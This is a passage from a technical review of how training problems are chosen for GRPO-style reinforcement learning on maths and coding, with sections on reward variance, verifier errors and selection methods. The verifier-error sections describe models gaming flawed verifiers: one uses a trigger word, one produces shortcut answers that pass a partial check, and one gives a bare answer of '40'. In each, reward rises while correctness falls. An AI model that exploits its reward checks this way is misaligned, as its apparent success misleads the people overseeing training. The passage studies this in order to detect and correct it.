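Chakma and colleagues checked this model by recording its predictions before collecting the data. It predicted agreement of 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64, and they measured 0.85 and 0.87. The required number of attempts depends on how many problems lie near the cut-off, so a different model or dataset would need its own calculation.

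Most of the instability in lists of hard problems comes from sampling. With 32 attempts per problem, two lists from the same trained model had an agreement of 0.80, while lists from separately trained models had 0.75. Sampling alone therefore produced about 81% of the disagreement between training runs. Agreement also depends on how a developer combines the attempts. Pooling 128 attempts into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while requiring a problem to count as hard in each of four blocks of 32 gave 0.79.

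### Why do these problems improve slowly?

Chakma and colleagues also found a problem with the gradient evidence. The average gradient for a hard problem comes from fewer right answers, so it contains more noise, and noise makes any two gradients look less alike. In their data, easy problems had a median of 65 right answers in 200 attempts, and unlearnable ones had eight. Suppose two problems have identical true gradients, and the noise in one rollout's gradient has ten times the squared length of the signal. Averaging over 65 right answers for each problem gives a cosine similarity of about 0.87, while averaging over eight gives about 0.44.

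Among problems with at least 11 right answers, the gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of unlearnable problems. When the researchers used exactly 11 right answers for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.88), so unequal sample sizes explain only part of the gap. The comparison included only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems, and these were the easier ones. Sample size is also a weaker explanation for the gap in the original experiment, where Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 rollouts per problem and so averaged over more right answers.

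Unlearnable problems don't seem to get too little weight in GRPO either. An unlearnable problem produced a mixed group in 2.1 training steps per run on average, compared with 3.1 for a learnable one. That difference is too small to explain why unlearnable problems improved almost three times as slowly. About 22% of the hard problems in this analysis produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. When unlearnable problems did produce a mixed group, dividing by the standard deviation enlarged their updates by about 17% more than those of easy problems.

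The cause of the slow learning therefore remains unclear, but selection by variance cannot detect it, because two problems with a pass rate of 0.05 have the same reward variance even if one improves almost three times as fast as the other. Methods that favour pass rates near 0.5 partly avoid the issue, because they seldom choose such hard problems.

An unreliable list of problems to filter out may do little harm in training. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters based on similar definitions of difficulty. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%. After five runs with each, accuracy on new problems differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to detect differences of that size, so the filters may not be equally good, but the result suggests that errors in a filter can have little effect on training even when they would undermine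 a claim about why particular problems are hard.

### Variance from verifier errors and guessing

A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers can create reward variance on a prompt the model never solves. If the verifier accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.1, the reward variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as for a prompt with a real pass rate of 0.1 and a reliable verifier.

More generally, let p be the real pass rate, f the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and m the probability that it rejects a right one. If these errors are random, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts is

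q = f + J · p, where J = 1 − f − m

and the reward variance is q(1 − q). In the one-parameter policy, however, the slope of the expected reward is J · p(1 − p). Only this quantity shows how strongly training pushes the model towards right answers.

| Real pass rate | Verifier | Share accepted | Reward variance | Slope towards right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Reliable | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
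| 0 | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.109 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | Reliable | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Misjudges 20% of right and wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Filtering by variance can concentrate verifier errors in the training batch. With a reliable verifier, dynamic sampling discards every group from a prompt that the model never solves. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, 57% of groups of eight from such a prompt contain both accepted and rejected answers, and these mixed groups stay in the batch. If the model solves the prompt 1% of the time, 60% of groups are mixed, compared with 8% under a reliable verifier, and 91% of the accepted answers are wrong.

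Error rates in real verifiers can be higher than this. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If it accepted a random 33.6% of the wrong answers to a prompt that the policy never solves, the reward variance would be 0.223, or 89% of the maximum.

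Not every verifier error creates variance. If the answer key is wrong, the verifier may reject all the right answers, and the prompt will look unsolvable. If the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, variance appears, and training then reinforces that mistake.

Guessing can create variance even when the verifier makes no errors. A model that picks at random from four options has a pass rate of 0.25 and a reward variance of 0.1875, three quarters of the maximum. About 90% of groups of eight samples will contain both right and wrong answers. Training can raise the pass rate because the same option is correct every time, unlike with a coin-tossing verifier. But the model may only memorise that the answer to this question is C, which won't help it with other questions.

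Guessing also shifts which questions a variance filter selects. Suppose the model works out the answer in a share k of its rollouts and guesses among four options in the rest. The pass rate is k + (1 − k)/4, which reaches 0.5 when k is one third. The filter would therefore favour questions the model can solve without guessing a third of the time, rather than half. Asking for a written answer instead of a letter would remove most of this effect, because a random guess would rarely be right.

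### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO with random verifier errors, very large groups and small steps. They found that the model improves if the quantity J above is positive, stays the same on average if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. J is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

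They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changing some of the verifier's decisions. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Right programs rejected (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
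| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |

The direction of change matches the theory. Rad and colleagues also predict that as long as J is positive, errors affect only the speed of learning, and the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a reliable verifier. The experiment was too short to confirm this. The prediction also assumes that training doesn't penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. In their theory, a model trained with that penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training wouldn't make up for the errors.

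At the same J of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. The theory's result for late training suggests the opposite, because errors disappear faster there when the verifier never rejects a right answer. The start of training may explain the difference better. Accepting 70% of wrong programs increases the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. In the one-parameter policy, with groups of eight and a pass rate of 0.128, the push towards right answers is about 25% stronger when the verifier's only errors are rejecting right answers than when they are accepting wrong ones.

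Verifier errors are more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines verifiers that wrongly accept answers containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that with "python" as the trigger, accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a reliable verifier. The paper also varied how often the trigger worked. At 80%, training was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the model stopped using the trigger and learned almost normally, probably because answering correctly is rewarded more often than using the trigger once the model can solve more than half of the problems.

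Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this kind of error makes reward rise while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones. Let a be the share of all answers that it accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are right is then a(1 − h), and it falls when

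a · (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of increase of a)

For example, if the verifier accepts 50% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, 35% of all answers are right. If training raises acceptance to 60% but half of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 30% of all answers are right, even though the average reward has risen by ten points.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start of training can determine whether correctness rises or falls. In a small simulated problem, correctness rose when this share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout the recorded period when it was 50%. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they are, so training on them can make them more common.

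Moya and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2 model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

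J can't explain this collapse. A verifier that accepts every right answer can't have a negative J. If the model began by reproducing the mixture it had trained on, the verifier at first accepted 43% of wrong answers, so J was 0.57. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts improvement at that value if the errors are random. But the verifier accepted the same kind of wrong answer every time, and the model learned to produce it. By the end, the verifier accepted about 99% of wrong answers and J was close to zero.

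Reward variance wouldn't have revealed the problem. With 99.4% of answers accepted, the variance is only about 0.006, so a filter would treat the task as mastered. Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably detect accepted errors from the prompts, responses and scores alone, because the record would be the same if those answers were right. Independently checking some accepted answers solves this. When they used the true labels of a random quarter of accepted answers to correct the updates, 95.2% of test answers were right.

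This experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to find, and wrongly accepted answers don't always become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

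Even a verifier that judges every final answer correctly can reward bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model had to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. Its solution treated the region as a square of area 256, multiplied this by 1/8 and got 32. The answer is right, but the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4.

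Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind correct answers. It gave lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training. Some of the rare correct answers to unlearnable problems may therefore be accidents from which the model can learn little. Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because they hadn't stored the responses from training.

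Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, asked whether differences among right answers reveal unsound reasoning. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 272 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. For each right solution, they measured how similar its wording and meaning were to those of the others. Annotators then judged the reasoning in the most and least typical right solutions to each of 126 problems, without knowing which was which.

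| Reasoning behind the right answer | Most typical solution (%) | Least typical solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 47 | 31 |
| Contained an error that the model corrected | 31 | 34 |
| Contained an uncorrected error or too little support | 22 | 35 |

The least typical solutions more often contained contradictions, wrong formulas or misread conditions. Both solutions in each pair reach the correct answer to the same problem, so neither difficulty nor the final answer can explain this difference. Rewarding a model for unusual solutions, as some methods do, may therefore also reward mistakes.

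Son and colleagues instead give right answers a bonus for being similar to the other rollouts in the group, so rewards can differ even when every answer is right. In their main run, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.5% on five maths benchmarks, against 49.5% for plain GRPO. But over three runs the average gain was only 1.7 points, and individual runs of each method varied by about 2 points. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.4 points.

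The effect on reasoning looks larger. On 100 problems that four differently trained models all answered correctly, 18% of solutions from the model with the bonus were unsound, compared with 32% for plain GRPO and 37% for a model whose training had favoured less typical solutions. But similarity is a rough guide to sound reasoning, because several rollouts can share the same mistake and all receive a high bonus, while a valid method that the model seldom uses receives a low one.

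## Does choosing by variance beat other ways of choosing?

A fair test compares a selection method with random selection from the same pool of problems, using the same number of rollouts, labels and training steps, and repeats each run with several seeds. The random baseline matters because it can be hard to beat, as the online DPO experiments showed. Equal rollouts matter because LILO and VCRL made their gains in the same number of training steps as their baselines but generated more rollouts. Most studies of rival methods also fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

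### Training on a single problem

The choice of problems should matter most when there are very few, as with the eight questions that CONST selects. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 maths problems for 500 steps and recorded its average accuracy on each problem during each pass through the data. They then ranked the problems by the variance of those averages. This historical variance differs from reward variance, which compares rollouts from one policy at one time. The table shows both for three invented problems.

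| Accuracy in four passes | Average reward variance | Historical variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0.094 | 0.156 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

A problem that the model solves half the time throughout training has the highest possible reward variance but no historical variance. High historical variance means that accuracy on the problem changed during training, usually because the model learned to solve it.

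The researchers then trained the original model on one problem at a time, with 128 copies in each batch and eight rollouts per copy. Training on the problem ranked 13th raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 35.9%.

Many lower-ranked problems worked about as well. The next table shows accuracy on MATH-500, which was 36.0% before training.

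| Rank by historical variance | Accuracy after training on that problem alone (%) |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 74.0, 70.6, 65.6, 64.0 |
| 11, 13, 16, 17 | 64.0, 74.4, 67.0, 67.2 |
| 605, 606 | 71.8, 64.4 |
| 1,201 and 1,209 | 71.4, 72.2 |
| 1,207 and 1,208 | 54.0, 45.0 |

The eight high-ranked problems average about 68%, as do the two from the middle. Problems 1,201 and 1,209 average 72%. The two clear failures almost never earned a reward, one because its answer key was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Each figure is the best score from any point in the run, so all of them are somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues warn that historical variance isn't necessarily the best way to choose a single problem.

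Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the problem's answer. Training with only an entropy bonus and no reward still raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 63.4%. Part of the gain seems to come from learning to give answers in the expected format, which a model could learn from many different problems.

The top-ranked problem provides an accidental test of reward variance. Its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of the model's answers were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8, so correcting the key would raise the initial reward variance from about 0.06 to 0.24. The model reached 73.4% on MATH-500 with the corrected key and 74.8% with the original one, so quadrupling the initial variance had no visible benefit. However, with the original key the model learned to answer 12.8 within 100 steps, so any large difference in variance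 would have been brief.

Test accuracy kept rising after the model had nearly mastered its only training problem. A few groups probably still contained both right and wrong answers, since at a pass rate of 0.99, about 10 of the 128 groups in each batch would include a mistake. The entropy bonus also mattered, since without it there was little improvement after step 150.

Wang and colleagues compared selection by variance with random selection once, using the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the 16 problems with the highest historical variance gave an average score of 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems. More than half of that 2.3-point lead came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and they tried only one random set. Training on the top-ranked problem alone also gave 40.2%, and training on the full set gave 42.8%.

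Researchers can also choose or write a single problem for the skills it covers. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a synthetic problem combining several subjects and a broader range of skills worked better than individual existing problems.

### A rarely solved problem and a rarely failed one

In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on two problems, one that it solves about one time in eight and another that it solves about seven times in eight. In a group of eight samples, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of +2.65 and a lone failure an advantage of −2.65. The pairing is meant to give each update one strong example to copy and one to avoid.

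Both problems have a reward variance of 0.109, less than half the maximum. At these pass rates, all eight samples in a group get the same reward 34% of the time and give no signal, so only 43% of updates would get a signal from both problems. The researchers choose the pair once, before training, but the pass rates will change as the model learns.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight answers is right.

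| Training problems and algorithm | AIME 2025, pass@8 (%) | MATH-500, one answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 45.8 |
| Two with the highest historical variance, GRPO | 16.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard and easy pair, weighted GRPO | 22.2 | 65.6 |
| Hard and easy pair, ordinary GRPO | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| All 1,209, GRPO | 25.2 | 76.2 |

Pang and colleagues emphasise that the model scored 22.2% on AIME after training on their pair, compared with 16.8% after training on the other pair. The untrained model scored 21.5%, so most of the difference came from the other pair making the model worse. On MATH-500, the pair with high historical variance gave better single answers.

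A more serious problem is the 5.9-point gap on AIME between weighted and ordinary GRPO. Weighted GRPO scores a wrong answer −100 instead of −1, but GRPO's normalisation cancels this change almost entirely, so with the paper's settings the advantages differ by only one or two parts in a million. The gap must therefore come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. If it is chance, the 5.4-point lead over the high-variance pair could be chance too.

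The hard problem came from the 2025 AIME, which was also one of the tests. The researchers removed it from the test so the model couldn't gain by memorising its answer. But the model still trained on a problem from the same exam, while both problems in the comparison pair came from the general pool of 1,209.

The researchers also tried three more pairs with other hard problems from that exam. These pairs scored 23.3% to 27.7% on AIME, compared with 16.2% to 17.1% for three pairs chosen by historical variance. On MATH-500, they scored 72.6% to 75.5%, compared with 67.3% to 68.0%. The researchers describe removing only the original problem from the AIME test. If the others stayed in, memorising one could add a little over three points, which is too little to explain the whole AIME gap.

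These extra pairs are the best evidence for the method. They don't show that the pass rates were responsible, because no comparison paired a random AIME problem with a random one from the general pool. The easy problem in the original pair ranked last of 1,209 by historical variance, another sign that a low rank doesn't make a problem useless.

### Are the hardest problems the best?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) come closer to a fair test in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They sampled several answers to each problem, then trained separate models on the hardest tenth, the easiest tenth, a tenth around the median and a random tenth. Every model trained for the same number of steps on the same number of problems and rollouts. The table gives each accuracy gain in percentage points. In the second task, the model must track which person holds which object after a series of swaps.

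| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Object tracking, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Object tracking, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Object tracking, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

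The hardest tenth won every comparison. On GSM8K, it often beat the easiest tenth by around 30 points, but it beat random selection by only 1 to 5 points. On object tracking, it beat random selection by 4 to 15 points, but a tenth of that training set is only 12 problems, so the result could depend heavily on which 12 were drawn at random.

The gains on GSM8K are surprisingly large. A gain of 39.4 points means Qwen3-14B started no higher than 60.6% in this experiment, but Su and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 92.6% without any steering. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format, as it did in the single-problem experiments.

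These results are consistent with selection by reward variance. GSM8K is easy for most of these models, so they nearly always solve many of the problems near median difficulty, and the hardest tenth includes more that they solve only sometimes. For Qwen3-4B, the hardest problems produced mixed groups in 34% of training steps, the middle ones in 25%, random ones in 19% and the easiest in 4%. Across all the models and tasks, the share of steps with mixed groups explained about two thirds of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.66). Pikus and colleagues didn't test a set with pass rates near 0.5, so we can't tell from their experiment whether harder problems would beat such a set.

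Training on the hardest tenth also raised pass@8 on 15 harder problems from the 2025 AIME, from 33.3% to 40.0%, a gain of one problem.

### What training on each level of difficulty does

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about hard problems. The researchers sampled eight answers to each problem in MATH, grouped the problems by the results, and trained on each group with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

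| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | DeepSeek-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Solved eight times | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Solved at least once | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Never solved | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

(One passage in the paper excludes problems solved all eight times from the fourth row.)

Training on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts gave little or no improvement. The results of Pikus and colleagues differ, probably because they counted different problems as hard. The hardest tenth of an easy dataset can include many problems that the model occasionally solves.

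Dropping the unsolved problems beat training on everything by at most one point. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead was 0.5 points and depended on one extra AIME answer. The paper lists this model's average after training on all the data as 37.6% in one table and 36.7% in another, a discrepancy nearly twice the size of the lead. The study also has no random subset for comparison.

Thirty more runs each trained the smallest model on a single problem. The next table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH-500, which was 64.0% before training.

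| Type of problem | Average of ten runs (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.3 | 65.0 | 68.6 |
| Medium | 67.3 | 64.6 | 72.0 |
| Hard | 63.5 | 48.0 | 71.4 |

The hard problems gave the least predictable results. Three never earned a reward, and the models trained on them barely changed. The other seven reached a training reward of nearly 1, but the test scores of the models trained on them ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%. The problem that led to the highest score had a reward of 0.43 at the start of training, so it probably wasn't hard and its eight initial failures were bad luck.

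The worst result came from a geometry problem on which the model received a reward for answering "40" with no reasoning. GRPO reinforced this behavior, and the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46.

The researchers looked for changes inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Medium problems strengthened the most features associated with reasoning and weakened few. Easy problems pushed the models toward direct calculation and short answers. Hard problems brought out 35 features that didn't emerge with the other groups, compared with five for easy problems and four for medium, but they also weakened the most existing features. The researchers identified reasoning features by the words that activated them, so some of these changes may reflect a different writing style rather than better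 or worse reasoning.

Hard problems can become more useful when they are reversed. The researchers replaced a number in each problem with an unknown, supplied the original answer and asked the model to find the missing number. Training on the reversed problems gave an average of 36.9%, about the same as training on the full dataset.

### Gradients and learning trajectories

Reward variance affects the length of a problem's gradient, but not its direction. For a small training step on one problem, the improvement on a separate validation set is roughly

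η · ‖g_val‖ · ‖g‖ · cos φ

where η is the learning rate, g_val is the validation gradient, g is the problem's own gradient and φ is the angle between them. Suppose one problem has a pass rate of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.1, and another has a pass rate of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.5. If the gradients are otherwise alike, their lengths are proportional to 0.25 and 0.09, and the second problem helps almost twice as much.

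GradAlign selects problems whose gradients agree with those from validation data. This could identify high-variance problems that teach the model nothing transferable. But Chakma and colleagues found that rarely solved problems have the noisiest gradient estimates, so ranking problems by measured agreement could undervalue them.

LIMR instead favours problems whose rewards follow the model's overall progress during a training run. Like historical variance, this method requires a training run before selection can begin. LIMR used it to choose 1,389 problems from a pool of 8,523 olympiad problems.

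In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether LIMR's results came from its selection or from the pool it selected from. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times on LIMR's selection and three times on random sets of the same size from the same pool.

| Training problems | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR's selection | 70.9 | 85.4 | 38.0 |
| Random, same pool | 69.7 | 86.8 | 38.1 |
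| Random, a more varied pool | 69.1 | 83.8 | 36.8 |

LIMR looks better than random selection when the random problems come from the more varied pool, but it has no consistent advantage over random selection from its own pool. When methods select from different pools, a better result may therefore be due to the pool rather than the method.

### Choosing by what happens inside the model

The main method in *CircuitLens* needs no rollouts. Chen and colleagues first found 46 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered more for predicting olympiad-style text than for simple arithmetic. They then ran each of 17,186 problems through the model once and measured how strongly these heads responded, correcting for the problem's length. They expected the problems with the strongest responses to be the most useful.

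The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 1,000 training steps. The average covers GSM8K, AIME 2024 and three other benchmarks. The first four rows each come from five runs, and the other rows each come from three.

| Training problems | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average (%) | Zero-variance groups at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 83.8 | 16.5 | 45.2 | 40 |
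| Weakest response | 85.8 | 14.9 | 46.0 | 28 |
| Middle response | 83.5 | 17.1 | 45.6 | 24 |
| Strongest response | 84.3 | 16.6 | 45.7 | 44 |
| Strongest response in 46 random heads | 85.7 | 15.8 | 45.7 | 33 |
| LIMR's selection, from the other pool | 85.4 | 15.4 | 46.2 | 7 |
| All problems | 83.7 | 17.5 | 44.6 | 53 |

Training on the problems with the weakest response gave the best results of the first four sets on GSM8K and two other benchmarks, but the worst on AIME. The best choice therefore depends on the test. It also seems to depend on the pool, because the same method made no detectable difference among the olympiad problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the pool is already narrow, the problems differ too little for selection to have much effect.

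Model size seemed to matter too. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the problems with the strongest response gave 65.4% on MATH-500, compared with 63.6% for random problems and 62.4% for those with the weakest response. But this reversal depends heavily on one of the three seeds. Without that seed, the strongest-response problems average 63.7% and the random ones 64.0%.

One seed also accounts for half of the larger model's lead over random selection on GSM8K, which falls from 2.0 points to 1.0 without it. With five seeds, a standard permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins on every seed. Each run took about 300 GPU-hours, which helps explain why many studies report only one run.

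The last column of the table offers indirect support for choosing by reward variance. Across the seven training sets, the share of zero-variance groups has a correlation of −0.82 with average accuracy, so sets that still produced mixed groups at the end of training tended to give better models. Training reward had almost no correlation with test accuracy. But the correlation for zero-variance groups weakens to −0.41 without the two extremes, LIMR's selection and the full dataset. The seven accuracy averages are also close, all within 1.6 points of each other.

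Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IRDS*, combine internal features with pass rates. Their method groups the features from a sparse autoencoder into 256 clusters, many of which correspond to recognisable topics such as geometry or counting divisors. It gives each problem one weight for difficulty and another for its expected reward variance. With s right answers out of eight, the second weight is

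(s + 1)(9 − s) / 110

which is 0.227 for four right answers and 0.082 for none or eight. The method then builds up the training set one problem at a time, each time adding the problem that contributes most to what the set already covers. Two nearly identical problems would therefore rarely both be chosen, even if both had high reward variance.

The researchers used each method to choose 20% of the same maths dataset. They also removed parts of IRDS in turn. The table gives overall accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

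| Selection method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.2 | 46.5 | 22.1 |
| LIMR | 63.1 | 50.2 | 21.5 |
| IRDS | 67.0 | 54.2 | 22.6 |
| IRDS without the variance weight | 47.9 | 44.7 | 18.5 |
| IRDS without the difficulty weight | 63.8 | 52.9 | 21.9 |
| Both weights, but no check for overlap | 60.4 | 51.2 | 21.2 |

Removing the variance weight reduced performance the most and left every model worse than random selection did. Without it, the method favoured problems that the model never solved. Removing the difficulty weight reduced performance much less. These results are the clearest evidence here that reward variance is a useful part of a selection method.

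These results are weaker evidence for using variance alone. The version without a difficulty weight still checks for overlap, and the researchers didn't test a simple ranking by p(1 − p). Multiplying the two weights without checking for overlap did worse than the full method on every model, and slightly worse than random selection on Llama. Each result also comes from a single seed. LIMR beat random selection by nearly seven points on Qwen3-4B in this study, but showed no consistent advantage when Chen and colleagues repeated their runs with a different model and pool.

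The advantage of IRDS didn't fully carry over to other subjects. Across two programming tests and one reading comprehension test, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.9% with IRDS and 65.9% with random selection. The other two models scored 1.6 and 2.7 points higher with IRDS.

### The cost of choosing

Equal training budgets can hide the work that selection requires beforehand. The table estimates this for the main experiments.

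| Method | Work before the final training run | Answers needed for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Historical variance | 512,000 rollouts and 500 training steps | All 1,209 problems |
| Hardest tenth of GSM8K | About 37,000 rollouts | All 7,473 problems |
| IRDS | About 320,000 rollouts, and training an autoencoder | All of about 40,000 problems |
| Response of attention heads | One forward pass per problem, and about eight GPU-hours to find the heads | None |

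Historical variance saves no compute if a developer uses it only once, because they have already trained on the full dataset. It could save compute if the same selection worked for several models. Wang and colleagues had some success using the ranking from their 1.5-billion-parameter model to train other models.

Pikus and colleagues recommend hard problems to developers who can label only a few, but their method has to check answers across the whole pool to find those problems. To avoid that, a developer would need to estimate difficulty another way, such as from disagreement among the answers, but vote entropy, one measure of that disagreement, did worse than random selection when Xiao and colleagues tried it. Measuring the response of attention heads would require people to label only the chosen tenth, but the developer would still have to know whether to choose the strongest responses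 or the weakest.
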